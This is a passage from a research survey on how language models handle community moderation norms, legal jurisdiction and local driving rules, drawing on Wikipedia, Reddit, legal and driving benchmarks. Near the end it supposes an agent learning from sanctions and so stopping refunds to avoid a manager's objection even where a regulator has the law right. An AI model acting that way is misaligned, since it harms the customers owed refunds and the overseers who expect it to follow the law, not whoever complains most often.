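So GPT-4's general idea of neutrality seems to have matched the public's idea well and the community's less well. Part of the difference may come from a second norm, that editors should change only the part of a sentence that needs correcting. GPT-4 was given the task of making sentences neutral, and it seems to have treated general polishing as part of that task.

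The editors' decisions are an imperfect guide to the policy, though. One biased sentence stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which strengthens the claim, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat".

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current ones.

### Where editors find problems

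For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models, to find out how the models affect contributions in practice. The editors described breaches of three central policies. Models wrote in a promotional tone, with phrases such as "it's one of the best", which breaks the neutrality policy. They cited junk commercial websites or gave no source, which breaks the policy that readers must be able to verify claims. They also made up facts and references, which breaks the ban on original research.

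Only some of this is a failure to learn a local norm. Almost any publication would object to an invented reference, but Wikipedia's standard for a reliable source is more local, as is its objection to praise that would be normal in a travel guide.

Experienced editors corrected these problems before publishing. One received praise for a section from an editor who didn't know ChatGPT had copyedited it. Newcomers had more trouble because they didn't know the community's norms well enough to judge whether the model had followed them. One said that even after several readings he couldn't tell which parts of a model's text to remove.

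The reactions they got were sometimes hard to learn from. Another participant published a draft and promptly received a message saying that it looked like a language model's work and that the community didn't want such material. Objecting to a text's origin does little to help its author find the sentences that broke a policy. The interviews cover only 16 people, most of them experienced editors, so they can't show how common these problems are.

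### Adding past decisions to the rules

Work on Reddit provides more direct evidence about examples, and suggests that written rules alone aren't enough. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models instructed to enforce a community's rules were only moderately accurate, and struggled with rules other than those against incivility and hate speech. A possible explanation comes from Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), who argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the same words mean different things in different communities, and that moderators settle those meanings by discussing difficult cases and hearing appeals.

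Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how much past decisions help a model that already has the rules. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice with a probability instead of writing an answer. For each Reddit comment, the model had to name the rule the comment broke or answer that it broke none. In one condition, the model received all the subreddit's rules. In the other, it also received the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, with the decision on each. Half the comments broke no rule, so a model that approved every comment would score 50%.

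| Model and communities | Rules only | Rules and five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six largest subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, full range of subreddits | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Laya, six largest subreddits | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, full range of subreddits | 35.8% | 37.1% |

In the six largest subreddits, the examples raised the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%, while its accuracy on permitted comments hardly changed. So the examples helped Jev tell which comments broke which rule, and did not just make it stricter. Laya gained almost nothing from them. For comparison, Mazzoni and Failla quote a best score of 57.7% on the full range for GPT-5.2, which was given more of the surrounding context but no past decisions.

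The system chose its five examples from a much larger store. The largest of the six subreddits, r/changemyview, supplied 1,583 pairs of comments, so its five examples were the closest matches among more than 3,000 decisions. A new moderator would have no such archive. The smaller gain across the full range may be partly due to smaller stores, where the closest match is less similar.

Jev may also have copied the decision on the most similar example without inferring any norm. In a test on Facebook's hate-speech policy, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of the 41 policy categories in the examples with arbitrary labels. Jev chose the right answer 52.5% of the time with arbitrary labels and 50.9% with the real names. It didn't need the names' meanings, which is evidence that it used the examples. But matching each new comment to a similar example would produce the same result.

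### Which examples help

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared a written policy with past decisions on the social media platform Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 when given the full policy and 0.59 when given ten typical examples of each kind of violation plus ten safe posts. It did worse when given short definitions of the violations. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so the two higher scores are practically the same. Bluesky's policy covers a whole platform and deals with matters such as pornography and threats, so it is closer to a general norm than most subreddits' rules are.

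When Majumdar and colleagues used the most similar past violations instead of typical ones, the models did worse and flagged too many posts. The choice of safe examples probably explains why this seems to contradict Jev's result. The ten safe posts came from a separate collection by organisations such as news outlets and universities, so nearly every example that resembled the new post was a violation, and the models may have treated the whole subject as off limits. Jev's examples could include similar comments that broke no rule. Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on a text version of the Bluesky posts, using the five most similar posts whether or not they were safe, and its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

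A few examples may not be enough to override a model's strong defaults. *GMP* (2026) changed the rules that models had to apply and found that adding two worked examples to the prompt raised F1 by an average of only 0.03 across six models. The models still had trouble setting aside their default standards for what is unsafe. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports much larger gains from a system that retrieves past cases and decides by a vote among them. On r/braincels, 87.9% of the comments it flagged were violations, compared with 68.3% for an ordinary prompt with examples. The system also uses a structured analysis of each comment's meaning, so the better choice of examples may account for only part of the gain.

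Mixing examples from different communities can make a norm seem harder to put into words than it is. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how well criteria expressed in words could predict removals. For r/Jokes, they scored 0.904, against 0.923 for a combined predictor, so moderators' decisions there could be explained almost entirely in words. When the researchers pooled several subreddits, the verbal criteria captured less, because differences between the communities' rules looked like unspoken judgement. A learner should therefore keep each community's decisions separate.

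### When moderators disagree

Past decisions are also inconsistent. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones, and found that moderators disputed roughly one case in seven. Many disputes began with a crude automatic filter. For example, a bot removed a harmless comment because it contained the word "europoor", and a human moderator restored it. A model that learned from the bot's decision would learn a norm that the community's moderators reject.

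Alipour and colleagues gave six models a subreddit's name, description and rules, but no past decisions. The best, Llama 70B, had an average F1 over the two possible decisions of 0.61 when human moderators had agreed and about 0.51, close to guessing, when they had disagreed. Disputed cases may have no settled norm for the model to learn, and the study counted whichever decision came last as correct.

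### What the models may already have read

These norms are real and have real stakes, but researchers can't control what a model's training data included about them, because Wikipedia's policies and edit histories are public, as are most Reddit discussions. Alipour and colleagues used only decisions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that language models would not have influenced the moderators. Using older decisions also makes it more likely that the tested models were trained on the discussions.

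The weak results on Wikipedia's neutrality policy are more informative than strong ones would have been, because a model could have scored well just by recalling its pretraining data.

A model's training data may also be one-sided. When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, its text disappears from the page, so training text collected later contains mostly what the community allowed and few of the violations that show where the limits are. This might be one reason adding past removals to the prompt helps.

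Two changes to these tests would make it easier to separate recall from learning. Researchers could give Jev equally similar examples from a different subreddit, much like giving TidyBot another household's examples. They could also look for subreddits that changed a rule after a model's training text was complete. They could then test the model on comments that the old rule allowed and the new one forbids, and count how many decisions under the new rule it needs to see before it stops applying the old one.

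## Tests across legal jurisdictions

Unlike a model that moderates r/Jokes, an agent that deals with the law may first have to work out which jurisdiction's rules apply. Suppose a 16-year-old in Munich buys a year's membership from an online fitness company in Los Angeles, and the company's AI agent handles her account. Her parents find out and demand a refund, but she wants to keep the membership.

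*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar purchase to show how laws differ. Under German law, the contract may need approval from the girl's legal representative, before or after the purchase. Under Californian law, she may be the one who can cancel it. Her parents' refusal could therefore invalidate the contract under German law but not under Californian law.

The agent could apply the wrong place's law, or choose the right place but get its law wrong. It could also find that two places' laws apply and handle the conflict between them badly. Researchers have tested the first two problems much more than the third.

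### Working out which law applies

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* predicts that AI systems will have to determine which jurisdiction's rules to apply. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a court first decides whether it has authority to hear a case, and then which country's law governs the dispute. A court may therefore apply another country's law.

A more basic difficulty for agents is that users often don't mention where they are. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones on 60 legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance. They wrote each topic in English and in Chinese, without naming a country.

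When the prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models showed the same tendency, so the language of the question mattered more than the developer's country.

Language is some evidence of where a person lives, so an ideal learner would use it too. But a Chinese-speaking student in Canada could get a confident answer about the wrong country. The 74.5% figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the instruction discouraged models from comparing countries or asking. Without that instruction, the American models assumed US rules in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts, and most of their other answers compared several countries or were general.

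A good answer can be short. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. They criticize an answer that states a general 30-day deadline and prefer one that explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease and the date of notice. Under the scoring rules of *WildSEEK* (2026), answers lose points for assuming US law without any cue, unless they clearly warn the user. In the membership case, if the agent asked where the girl lives, it would learn that German law may matter, but not whether it governs the contract.

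### Knowing the law of a particular place

Early language models often invented case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court reversed the lower court's decision. GPT-4 was wrong on 58% of the questions with a checkable answer, and Llama 2 on 88%.

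The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Among the regional appeals courts, they did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on three circuits in the Northeast. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential. A court's importance therefore doesn't reliably predict how accurate models are about its cases.

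The questions explain some of the difference between court levels. A question asking which court decided a case had one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the appeals courts and 94 for the district courts. A model can name the judge who wrote an opinion without being able to identify the conduct the opinion prohibits, so many of these questions tested knowledge of legal records more than norms.

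In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to what a person with a legal problem needs. They took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, removed location clues, and asked three models from late 2024 to identify and summarise the relevant law in three cities. Two lawyers compared the models' summaries with the provisions themselves.

| City | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error |
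|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

For Sydney, the models were wrong in 39% of answers citing the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, and in all 32 answers citing the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only the state of New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suggest that models make fewer errors about larger jurisdictions because there is more text about their laws.

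This is plausible, but the training data could not be inspected, and the jurisdictions also organise their laws differently. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, where the rules on a subject such as family law are spread over more statutes. Citing the wrong subsection counted as a minor error, so a statute's layout could also affect the results.

The researchers asked each question ten times and also found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer word for word, the less often that answer was wrong (a correlation of −0.89). An agent could treat disagreement among its own answers as a reason to look up the law.

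Newer models do far better when they can choose from a list of answers. *CrossLex* contains 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany. On questions that included the jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the correct outcome 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. But Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other recent models had all given the same answer, which removed many questions that are hard for such models.

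Small models' scores still varied by jurisdiction. Qwen3-8B scored 94.8% on Chinese law, 89.6% on Californian law and 57.1% on German law. A great deal of text about German law exists, so performance probably depends on how much of it a particular model saw in training. Strong models also have trouble with some less familiar subjects. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that leading models all had an F1 below 70% on a test of unemployment insurance law across US states.

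### Whose law the wrong answers come from

If models fall back on the law of the best-documented jurisdiction, their wrong answers should match that law. A yes-or-no test can't show this, because a wrong "yes" could have many causes. Researchers need answers they can trace to a particular jurisdiction, such as citations or exact figures.

Allens, an Australian law firm, found citations of this kind when it tested models on Australian law. Some citations were real but came from other jurisdictions, and UK and EU law influenced many answers. The models apparently borrowed from legal systems with some connection to Australia's rather than defaulting to American law.

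In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three Medicaid income limits in each of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, or 153 questions in all. Medicaid is a public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and its limits differ from state to state. The models had no access to documents and did little or no reasoning. They correctly answered 48–68% of the questions about pregnant women and infants, but only 21–28% of those about parents.

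Many of the errors matched another state's limit, though some of these could also have come from the correct state's own figures. On 37 questions, Claude gave the same wrong answer twice and that answer was another state's limit. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 47. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma, for example, was both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's own limit from 2018. After Feng excluded figures that the correct state had used in earlier years or reported in another form, 10 questions remained for Claude and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

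Some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, because the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit. Feng also tested whether models tended to answer for one state with figures they knew for another, and found no significant effect, though there was too little data to rule one out. Errors about parents came from outdated law at least as often as from other states' law. An agent that remembers the right state's old limit needs newer information, and reminding it which state it is in won't help.

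*CrossLex* appears to provide stronger evidence that models confuse jurisdictions. When asked to match each legal outcome to its jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 got the whole answer right 43.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible outcomes but fail to match them to the right legal system.

GPT-5.6's errors don't fit this explanation well. It matched each individual place correctly only 47–51% of the time, hardly more often than it matched all of them. A model that had confused China with Germany would usually still have been right about California. GPT-5.6 seems to have got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which suggests trouble with the format of the task. The researchers also kept a question only if three models agreed on the answer, and one of those models was GPT-5.6's predecessor, GPT-5.5.

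So models do sometimes use another place's law, but these tests don't show that they generally drift towards the best-documented one.

### Driving by the local handbook

An agent that can read a place's laws may not need to know them in advance. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that adapts a driver's plan to local traffic rules. GPT-4 receives the location, the plan, a description of the scene and a note of anything unexpected. It picks out keywords, the system retrieves the paragraphs of the local driver's handbook that contain them, and GPT-4 revises the plan. For example, LLaDA tells a driver from San Francisco not to turn right on a red light in New York City unless a sign permits it.

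The handbook can also help explain a sanction. In another example, drivers keep honking at a Californian in the leftmost lane of a German motorway. LLaDA generates advice to move right because the left lane is for overtaking and faster vehicles.

Without the handbook, GPT-4 gave inaccurate instructions in the researchers' examples. But the measured gains in driving were tiny. For a planner trained on driving in Singapore and tested in Boston, LLaDA's guidance reduced the average distance from a human driver's path from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Each plan covered only three seconds, which may seldom be long enough for a local rule to matter. LLaDA also gives drivers advice only when they ask, so it can't help someone who doesn't realise the rules have changed.

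*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested whether models could recognise where a road scene was set. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use scenes from six countries without naming the country, and the wrong options include actions that would be right elsewhere. The paper tested only small open models. On questions about what a scene showed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0% for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. Its score for Japan rose to 82.4% when it was given the relevant rule.

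Another model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, scored 2.0% on the same Japanese questions. This is far below random guessing, so it was probably choosing answers that fit other countries. But the Japanese questions were mostly about road signs, and a few unfamiliar signs could explain much of the gap. On questions about what the driver should do next, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better in Japan (77.5%) than in the United States (67.0%).

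The models needed a lot of help to achieve the higher scores, because the researchers had already identified the country and selected the rule that applied to the question. A mismatched rule lowered the scores, and a handbook covering all the countries did not consistently produce better scores than the one relevant rule. Many questions could also be answered from the selected rule without the image. Three models still scored about 65% with the rule alone, compared with 72–78% when they were also given the image.

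Ma and colleagues then trained models to give the same answers without the rule that they would give with it. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 57.9% to 75.7%. The training covered the same six countries as the test, so the result doesn't show that the model could drive in a seventh country without that country's handbook.

### When two laws disagree

No published test appears to put an agent under two conflicting laws and record what it does. The closest work tests related skills. *CrossLex* tests models on what each law requires, but never makes them act under more than one. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) has a model decide which courts have jurisdiction under EU rules in 60 invented cross-border cases. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent for Canada and Quebec, where federal, provincial and municipal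 rules can all apply to the same text, though such rules do not necessarily conflict.

A company can often comply with two laws even when they differ. The fitness company could ask for the parents' approval before every sale to a minor and let the minor cancel later. But once the girl's parents have refused and she insists on keeping her membership, the agent can't both refund the money and honour the contract.

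A direct test should include cases where legal rules determine which of the two laws applies, cases where one action satisfies both, and cases where no action does. Lawyers from both places would need to check these cases. The agent should first show that it can apply each law separately, since it might otherwise fail only because it doesn't know one of them. Researchers should also reverse the places, so that the girl lives in Los Angeles and the company is in Munich. An agent that followed Californian law in both versions might just be favouring the law it knew better.

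The agent would also need realistic choices, including pausing the account and consulting a lawyer. If it could only refund or refuse, its action wouldn't show whether it had noticed the conflict. When no action satisfies both laws, researchers could score whether the agent recognised the conflict, avoided steps it couldn't undo, and told the right person.

### Why more examples may not settle the conflict

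Suppose the company's records show that it kept the memberships of 200 German teenagers without their parents' approval. Californian law may govern the contracts, or German law may govern them and the company was not penalized because no parents complained. If the records are equally probable under both explanations, the agent learns nothing from the 200 cases about which law has authority.

Sanctions could mislead an agent that learns norms from them. If a manager in Los Angeles objects to every refund, while a German regulator intervenes in only one out of a thousand refusals, the agent will stop giving refunds. It will have learned whose disapproval it is more likely to meet, but the regulator may still be right about the law.

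Court rulings are better evidence because a court has to decide which law governs. One binding ruling could outweigh all 200 records. But a German court and a Californian court might each apply their own rules for choosing the law and reach different results. In that case, reading more rulings would make the agent more certain of what each court would do, but it still wouldn't know which court to obey.

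The company has to decide which legal risk to accept, and its agent shouldn't make that decision by extrapolating from past cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the law sometimes requires human agents to seek clarification from the person they act for. Here, the AI agent could leave the account unchanged, explain to the company how the two laws differ, and ask for a lawyer's decision.
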